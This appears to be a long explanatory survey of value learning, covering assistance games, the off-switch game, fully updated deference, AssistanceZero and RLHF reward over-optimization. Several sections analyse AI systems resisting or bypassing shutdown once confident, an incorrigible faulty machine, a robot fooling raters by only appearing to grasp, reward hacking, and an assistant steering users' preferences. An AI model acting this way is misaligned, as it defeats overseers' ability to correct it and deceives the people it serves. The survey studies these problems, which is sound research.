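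Sotala proposes that values are concepts people associate with good or bad feelings because those concepts summarize situations that were rewarding in the past. A learner could first work out what a particular person finds rewarding, then map how they feel about various concepts and use the map to predict how they would rank outcomes. This is a more detailed assumption about people than "they choose what they like", and psychologists can test parts of it. Sotala admits that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

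It also does not guarantee a consistent ranking. When someone's intuitions conflict, resolving one dilemma may weaken an intuition that matters in the next, so the order in which the person considers the dilemmas can determine the result. Sotala suggests that the learner might then nudge people toward the consistent values that would be easiest to satisfy, if their present values allow it. The child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask did something similar. The person's consent is supposed to distinguish Sotala's proposal from that case, so the learner must be able to recognize real consent.

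In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the search for a utility function is mistaken in principle. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning they cannot be weighed on a common scale. If so, the completeness condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fails, and there is no correct utility function to find. Spizzirri points out that designs built on uncertainty about a person's utility function cannot represent doubt about whether the person has one.

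The agent could instead keep a separate score for each value and discard only the plans that another plan matches or beats on every score. But it must eventually pick one of the remaining plans, and Spizzirri argues that to do so it must weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. That is true, but it also applies to people and to any other design that acts. The argument therefore counts more against claims that a learned utility function is the correct one than against using a utility function to make decisions. Designers would still have to choose how the agent settles conflicts that no fact about people settles, just as they must choose the weights between rival utility functions.

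Spizzirri's other main argument is that deployment changes what value terms mean. Suppose designers train an assistant to get a user's consent, understood as explicit approval, before it takes important actions. The assistant later becomes good at building emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. During training, nobody had needed to distinguish approval from unmanipulated approval. Spizzirri argues that more data in the old vocabulary would not help, because the problem is the vocabulary itself.

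Spizzirri attributes the trap to "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Dewey's agent never stops learning, but it is closed by this standard because its pool and evidence rule remain fixed. Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor, and proposes that more autonomous systems should develop their values through continuing interaction. Spizzirri acknowledges that whether such a system is possible is an open question. Its eventual values would also be hard to predict, and designers want some assurance about them.

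### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a learner does not have to observe each of a person's values, even though people have values about almost everything. For example, most people have never had the chance to show that they do not want a scorpion in their bedroom. Yet anyone can predict this about a stranger, because a scorpion threatens things the stranger almost certainly cares about, such as health.

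Many values are instrumental in this way. Suppose Miriam gets a flu shot. She believes that it will lower her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent, and she rates having the flu at −50 and not having it at 0. To her, the value of being vaccinated is the difference it makes:

$$(-50\times0.04)-(-50\times0.10)=3$$

If Miriam believed she was immune to flu, the shot would be worth nothing to her. A learner that understands how her dislike of flu relates to her interest in a vaccine can infer either from the other. De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function hides this connection because it records that she values vaccination at 3 but not why. An inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

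The criticism applies to learners that attach a reward to each situation separately. Dewey's formula already separates predictions from values. If the pool contains a function that scores only flu, the agent can work out a vaccine's value from its own predictions. Designers could therefore use a smaller pool of functions over the few things that people value for their own sake. They would still need evidence about those basic values, and interpreting it would still require assuming that people act sensibly on their beliefs, because Miriam would also get her shot if she wanted flu and chose actions that worked against her goals.

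False beliefs raise another problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. If someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, should the agent help him smoke? Soares describes a worse case, in which a system is supposed to bring its operator's friend to safety. It could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the money it saved on the operator, who would be pleased with everything she observed. Most people would say the system should do what its operator would want if she knew the facts. Designers must write that rule too, and it is harder to apply when knowing the facts would change what she cares about.

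### How close is close enough

Shah answers the doubt about a true utility function by changing the definition. Suppose someone could rank every possible sequence of actions from best to worst. Some utility function makes the best sequence optimal, and the learner can aim for that function. Another commenter objects that the ranking would involve many difficult judgments, and that nobody could say what standard would make them wrong. Shah replies that there is, in principle, a best way to make those judgments. In Shah's view, the learner doesn't have to match it exactly, because an inexact match only makes the outcome imperfect, and the outcome may be only very slightly worse than the best.

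This is right if the error is small everywhere. If the learned function is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of utility, as with the agent that compared two copies of itself. But the bound requires the function to be accurate for every plan the agent could carry out, including plans nobody has imagined. Suppose a function is accurate to within 0.1 for everything people have experienced, and the best of those outcomes is worth 10. Suppose it also gives a score of 100 to a warehouse of smiling machines that is worth nothing. An agent that can build the warehouse will build it and lose the full 10 points.

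Soares cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a specification wrong on a single dimension could lose nearly everything of value. Shah's defense is compatible with this thesis because the two concern different errors. An agent that weighs comfort against speed a little differently from its passengers will still give them a good drive, but one that gives no weight to whether they are conscious may not. The defense is also stronger for an agent with limited options, because such an agent has fewer chances to find outcomes that its utility function values incorrectly.

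A commenter on Shah's post suggests that the agent first learn only how people want to live while they work out their values, for example in a safe environment where they can think and talk to one another. It would then learn the full utility function from how they then lived. Shah observes that this still contains a mistake model, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter concedes that people are probably wrong about that too, but Shah thinks the result might still be close enough for a great future. Designers would have to specify less than a complete account of human error, but they would still have to decide that what people say about how they want to live outweighs everything else they do.

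## Learning the goal from a person who takes part

The guest who always takes tea is only having a drink, but he may behave differently if he knows that a robot is watching and will later make his drinks. He might name the tea he likes, push the coffee away or show the robot where the spare cups are. These actions don't get him his tea any sooner, but they help the robot understand him, and it can learn more from them if it recognizes that he is trying to help it learn.

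### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Its reward function, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, depends on the state of the world, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. Both players know the prior probability of each possible $\theta$, but only the person knows its actual value. They act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward.

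The robot's task is always to maximize the person's reward, without adopting the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees its owner go to the coffee machine every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

In Dewey's terms, the possible values of $\theta$ form the pool, and the evidence rule follows from Bayes's rule:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;P_0(\theta)\prod_t P(a^H_t\mid\text{history before }t,\;\theta)$$

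Here $P_0$ is the prior, and each factor in the product is the probability that a person who wants $\theta$ would take the action the robot saw. The robot cannot change $\theta$, so this learning process is uninfluenceable and the robot gains nothing by asking leading questions. The designers still have to supply the prior, the model of how people act, and the form of $R$, which puts all the candidates on one scale.

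That model has to allow for the person choosing actions in order to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. If she does that with the robot watching, it infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

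Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. The example proves that acting this way can be a mistake even from the person's point of view. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared a demonstrator acting alone with one who was teaching, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward parameters. The first went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The teaching demonstrator also visited other good spots, and the robot did better as a result. The robot learned most when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat unreliable. If it expects random behavior, it learns nothing from the demonstration, and if it expects perfect behavior, it can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same path.

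In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", which is close to what Dewey hoped for. But the best joint solution requires the person and the robot to agree on their policies before the game starts, and the researchers concede that nobody can program people this way.

### The off switch

The game's best-known application concerns whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change that.

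Suppose a robot has a plan to rearrange its owner's kitchen. It thinks that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. If she knows what she wants, she will allow a good plan and switch the robot off before a bad one, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

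The robot therefore waits and leaves its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person decides rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about the plan. If it expected her to press the switch at random, waiting would only risk losing a plan it already considered worthwhile.

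People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth $6-10\varepsilon$. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when she errs 40 percent of the time. More generally, if the robot gives the plan a probability $p$ of being good, and $p$ is at least one half, waiting beats acting by

$$10\,(1-p-\varepsilon)$$

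The robot waits if the owner's chance of error is smaller than its own chance of being wrong about the plan.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Gain from waiting if she never errs | If she errs 10% of the time | If she errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by waiting for its owner's decision, and it prefers to bypass her if she ever makes mistakes. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

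Their own model of error makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan of value $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on the plan's value. The second is what her interventions would cost if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also studied people of limited rationality, and again found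 that a machine must be uncertain about what the person wants if it is to leave its switch alone.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. An underconfident robot is bad at choosing which plan to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

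### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan only by waiting for the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the owner is wrong 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. If the robot can instead disable the switch and find out for certain what she wants by studying her, that is worth 5.5, after subtracting 0.5 for the studying. Once it knows what she wants, it has no reason to consult her.

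This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to the research program of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post imagines an AI that is meant to optimize people's preferences but sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in their favorite color. If it is uncertain only about the color, it has a reason to ask which color they prefer, but no reason to let horrified people switch it off. Every utility function it considers possible ranks a universe of paperclips above one without them.

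Making the uncertainty permanent would not help. The robot defers only because people's behavior is evidence about the goal, and from that evidence it can eventually learn what there is to learn. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining candidate utility functions and pursue the average as it would any fixed utility function. A capable machine might also foresee that it will stop deferring, and protect itself now so that it can act on what it learns later.

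If the machine's pool contains the right utility function and its evidence rule leads to it, a fully informed machine that ignores the off switch is doing what the person wants. If either the pool or the rule is wrong, the machine will ignore people while pursuing the wrong goal. An off switch is most valuable in this case, because people would use it to stop a machine whose designers had made a mistake.

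*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a mistake. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one machine out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about $\theta$. In 5 percent of all cases, the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. These cases lower the overall average by 2.5, more than the other 95 percent could raise it. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine gets 0 for shutting down and assigns a higher value to the risky action.

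If the machine is hard-wired to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations where it would receive the order. A large reward for shutting down makes the working machines shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned is enough if avoiding the order leads to a small loss, but not if it leads to a small gain.

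Carey also considers a safeguard in which the machine follows orders for a trial period and checks how well it can predict them. A machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and records both as the same action, will predict every order perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action forever. Carey concludes that the theorems about deference can't replace a shutdown mechanism that is small enough for engineers to verify and that should work even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. Such a mechanism seems feasible to Carey within the assistance framework, though the machine would need a reason not to remove it.

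Defenders of assistance games have several replies. First, they argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem, because a machine goes wrong in this way only if its pool or evidence rule was wrong to begin with. This is correct, but it means that uncertainty about the goal cannot protect people against errors in specifying that uncertainty. Second, even a machine that knows someone's goal perfectly may lack a fact she knows, which gives it a reason to let her intervene. That reason weakens as machines become better informed than people. Third, full information may be a long way off, which would give researchers time to improve the pool and the model of human error, though they would have to do so while the machine still accepted the improvements.

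A more promising reply draws on narrow value learning, in which the goals that people could teach machines include keeping people in control of them. A machine that had learned this goal would still obey a shutdown order even when it had nothing left to learn.

### People who are still learning what they want

In the assistance game, the person knows $\theta$ completely, but people often have to work out what they want. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a theorem about when doing so is worthwhile. They model this reflection as dividing an option into more specific versions and evaluating each one.

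Suppose a guest values tea at 5 without having thought about which kind. On reflection, she finds that green tea is worth 7 to her and black tea 3. If she asked only for tea and was equally likely to get either kind, she would get 5 on average. By asking for green, she gets 7. If she had found that she preferred black tea, she would have asked for that and also gained.

The theorem states that reflecting on one's best option has a strictly positive expected value under certain conditions:

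- The person's present valuation equals the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflecting.
- She is genuinely uncertain how the versions will compare, so that an exact tie has probability zero.
- The decision to reflect is not itself evidence about anything.
- Reflection costs nothing.

If each round of reflection causes a fixed loss, and the expected gains shrink toward zero, she should continue until the next expected gain would be less than the loss. With expected gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a loss of 0.4 per round, she should reflect three times, for an expected net gain of 2.3.

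London and Mohseni also show that reflection can sometimes resolve a conflict between values that have no common scale, by revealing a version of one option that is better on every value. Reflection can also help opponents. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that in a class of two-player games where one side's gain is initially the other's loss, when one player refines an option, both can expect to do better in the best resulting equilibrium. This result assumes that the newly discovered differences in payoff are independent for the two players. The assumption fails in games such as chess, where the rules keep the players' interests opposed.

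These results suggest that a good assistant should sometimes help people think before it asks what they want. However, the condition on average valuations concerns only what the person herself expects. An assistant that can predict her reflections better than she can might steer her towards an easily satisfied preference by mentioning only the distinctions that lead to it, and her expectations could still meet the theorem's conditions.

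### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. The original method converts the game into a problem for a single planner that must choose what the person would do under every possible goal. With ten goals and five human actions, there are $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, ways to assign an action to each goal at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the complexity by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method uses the fact that the person knows the goal and everything the robot knows, and it also works for people who are not perfectly rational. But even in later work, games usually had fewer than 20 possible goals.

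*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in the video game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid where each position can hold one of ten block types. Only the person sees the house plan. Every correct change to a block earns both players a point, and every incorrect change loses them a point.

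An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, could build a house when it knew the plan but was of almost no help when it did not. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

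AssistanceZero handles prediction and action separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of its own moves. In tests with a simulated person and new houses, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of PPO, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

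Training also required a model of human behavior, which supplies the evidence rule. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues had the most success with models that combined imitation and planning.

They then tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, and an expert human helper scored 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

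The experiment shows that a machine can learn a complicated goal from someone's actions without first receiving a description of it. But the designers did supply a collection of houses from which the assistant learned what people tend to build, recordings of how people build them, and a rule for scoring any house against any plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar game for language models, in which the hidden goals would be written descriptions of tasks, and other language models would play the user and judge the result. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and make sure the simulated users behaved like real ones.

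### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible assistance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that lasts $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has some preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then observe a reward between 0 and 1. They have no common language at first, so the person's actions must both earn reward and serve as signals.

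The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the total reward this pair would have earned. The researchers give learning algorithms for both players that guarantee a total of at least

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)\text{OPT}-\tilde O(T^{3/4})$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is about 63 percent of the best total. The second is the regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the regret falls to the order of $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds.

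The proof turns the choice of policies into a problem with diminishing returns. The assistant's policy pairs each human action with a response, and in each round the person uses whichever pair best suits the current preference. A new pair adds less when the person already has many to choose from. Efficient algorithms can reach 63 percent of the optimum for such problems, even though the number of possible policies is exponential.

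Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with a regret that grows usefully more slowly than $T$. RP = NP would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in games with as much structure as building houses. Both players want the same thing, so the difficulty doesn't come from conflicting interests.

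The positive result needs strong assumptions. The person has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, which excludes an assistant that changes what people want. The assistant must also observe an accurate reward after every round, so it relies on a reward signal as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

### Reading an action as a signal

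Some assistance games are much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which one action can completely reveal the person's goal. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top.

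Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wants this shape would always do so, while someone who wants the other shape would do so half the time. Its probability for the right shape rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

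It therefore puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted that shape and would have completed it. No action gets her the shape she wants, and the same is true whenever the robot initially gives that shape a probability below one third. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because her action is compatible with both goals.

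The robot does better if it assumes she is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would have put her block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others and the person loses nothing by taking it. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of human and robot actions.

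They call the resulting robot corrigible because the person can steer it to any of the goals, whatever it believed at first. This holds only for goals in its pool, and only if the person uses the signals as the robot expects. Someone who wants the mixed shape but casually starts at the side will now get the wrong one, although the more literal robot, with the same initial beliefs, would have built what she wanted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that people can at least control a robot more easily if it takes their actions as signals. This is convincing for people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, but a new user would first have to learn that starting at the side means something.

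## Rewards learned from people in trained systems

Assistance games are still mostly a research topic. Developers of language models usually learn what people want by a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to areas where reward functions are hard to design. Dewey had the same difficulty in mind, so RLHF may have recovered the main benefit of reinforcement learning in a different way.

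### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks that people could recognize but could neither define nor demonstrate. A person could in principle supply every reward, like the driving examiner with the dial. But the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the researchers trained a reward model to stand in for the person. Three processes ran side by side:

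- A policy acted in a simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to earn high rewards from the reward model.
- A person watched pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better.
- Another algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The last step requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats rewards much as chess treats players' ratings. If $\hat R(A)$ is the total reward that the reward model gives to clip $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

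$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

If the totals are 3 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, the model predicts that the person will choose $A$ with probability $\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2}\approx0.73$. If the person chooses $B$, fitting lowers the total for $A$ relative to $B$ and also changes the totals of similar clips. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability to 0.71.

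The formula is a version of noisy rationality, so the designers still supply an evidence rule. It fixes the unit of reward, because an option whose total is higher by 1 always has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The zero point remains arbitrary, since totals of 103 and 102 give the same prediction as totals of 3 and 2. The researchers therefore normalized the rewards before training the policy on them.

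They used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, without writing a formula for a good backflip. Training took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that, for comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It combined backward rotation with height and a few other quantities, and the resulting flip was much less elegant.

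On eight standard robot tasks that had a reward formula, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal in most of the games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the systems did.

The backflip is a clear example of the convenience Dewey hoped to recover, because the person only had to recognize a good backflip. But the method depends on people being able to judge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added lines to the image to help people judge depth.

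### From video clips to language models

Lambert illustrates the use of RLHF for language models with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer about which is better and no obvious formula for scoring them, but people can say which they prefer.

Developers usually start with a model that can already write fluent answers, which they call the reference model. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. They then let a copy of the reference model answer new questions, score its answers with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

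$$E_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two differ in the answers they give. The weight $\lambda$ controls how hard the policy optimizes the score. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. At the optimum, the policy gives the better-scoring answer 88 percent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

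Early results showed that the reward model learns what the raters prefer, whether or not the developers agree. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers asked raters to make sure that summaries were accurate, and collected 60,000 judgments. The raters preferred sentences copied straight from the source, so the models learned to copy. In OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write the longest ones allowed. Even so, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a model about nine times larger that had learned only from examples.

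### One estimate instead of a pool

Like Dewey's value learner, RLHF starts with many candidate reward functions (all those the reward model's network could represent) and uses evidence to compare them. But RLHF keeps only the candidate that best fits the evidence, whereas a value learner keeps every candidate that is still possible and weights each by its probability.

In the drinks example, suppose that 60 percent of guests prefer tea. A single reward model fitted to their comparisons scores tea higher than coffee by $\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41$, and a policy trained hard to maximize that score serves everyone tea. A value learner with the same evidence would ask each guest which they prefer, because it can predict that the answer will help it choose. The RLHF policy learns to ask only if raters saw some conversations in which it asked and preferred them. Language models often ask users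 what they want, but they do so because training has reinforced this behavior, not because they are uncertain about a goal.

Christiano and colleagues came a little closer to using a pool of candidate utility functions. They trained several reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. They called this way of choosing clips a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. They trained the policy on the average of the models' normalized scores, so the policy gained nothing by resolving the disagreement. They described their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

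Developers also usually freeze the reward model while they train the policy, so that the policy can't influence what the reward model learns, as the robot did with its leading question. But the policy soon produces outputs unlike those people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. However, continuing feedback also rewards behavior that fools the raters. The robot that only appeared to grasp needed no plan to deceive anyone, because training reinforced whatever the raters approved of.

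Another difference is that Dewey's agent uses its utility function to choose every action, while a language model doesn't use the reward model when it answers a user. Training has changed the language model's behavior, but Turner argues that the trained model need not have reward, or what the reward measured, as its goal. Even a perfect reward model would therefore not settle what the trained model's goal is.

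Lambert adds that standard reinforcement learning relies on a fixed number for each situation and action, whereas people's preferences drift, sometimes while they are labeling a long series of examples. The same person may also choose differently if the options are displayed differently. Lambert thinks a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number, often for many people at once.

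### What happens under strong optimization

A reward model is most reliable for outputs similar to the ones people have compared. Training pushes the policy toward outputs with high scores, including any that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

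Researchers call this over-optimization. Measuring it with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labeled the comparisons, the researchers fitted "proxy" reward models to its labels, and they then optimized the proxies. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score under reinforcement learning is roughly

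$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, for example, the gain peaks at 2.7 when $d$ is about 2.7, falls to 2.0 at $d=5$, and disappears at about 7.4. The proxy score keeps rising the whole time. Abandoning the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard.

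More comparisons help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that it grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The logarithm arises because comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, so the policy can do no better than the best response that was compared. The expected value of the best of $n$ random draws grows only with the square root of $\log n$, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 40 percent. Moving the policy further from the starting model does not help once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons.

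The rule fitted the experiments closely, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Their theory also assumes that the true rewards follow a bell curve. Still, given the slow growth, a few more hours of feedback might not specify a goal well enough for a much stronger optimizer, even though one hour was enough to specify a backflip.

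Developers often choose between reward models by testing how well they predict people's choices on a fixed set of examples, but this can select the wrong one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight settings, the story-writing models reached a higher rating when trained with the judges that answered at once. One reasoning judge also produced a better story-writing model when the researchers stopped the judge's own training at 79.2 percent accuracy than when they continued it to 82.3 percent.

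On average, writers trained with either kind of judge ended below their best rating, and the decline was about twice as large with the reasoning judges. A writer could also get high ratings while its stories became less varied. In one setting, 94 percent of a writer's stories began with the same line when its rating was highest.

Raychev and colleagues measured quality with a larger learned judge, which also answered without reasoning and may have shared the preferences of the judges that did well. They also had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories. In 42 of the pairs, it preferred the story from the writer trained by a judge that answered without reasoning. This is close to chance, so it is uncertain which kind of judge is better. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies reward models that judge robots from images, supports the more general point that accuracy on a fixed test does not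 determine how useful a judge is in training. It reports that a low prediction error need not mean good results after optimization.

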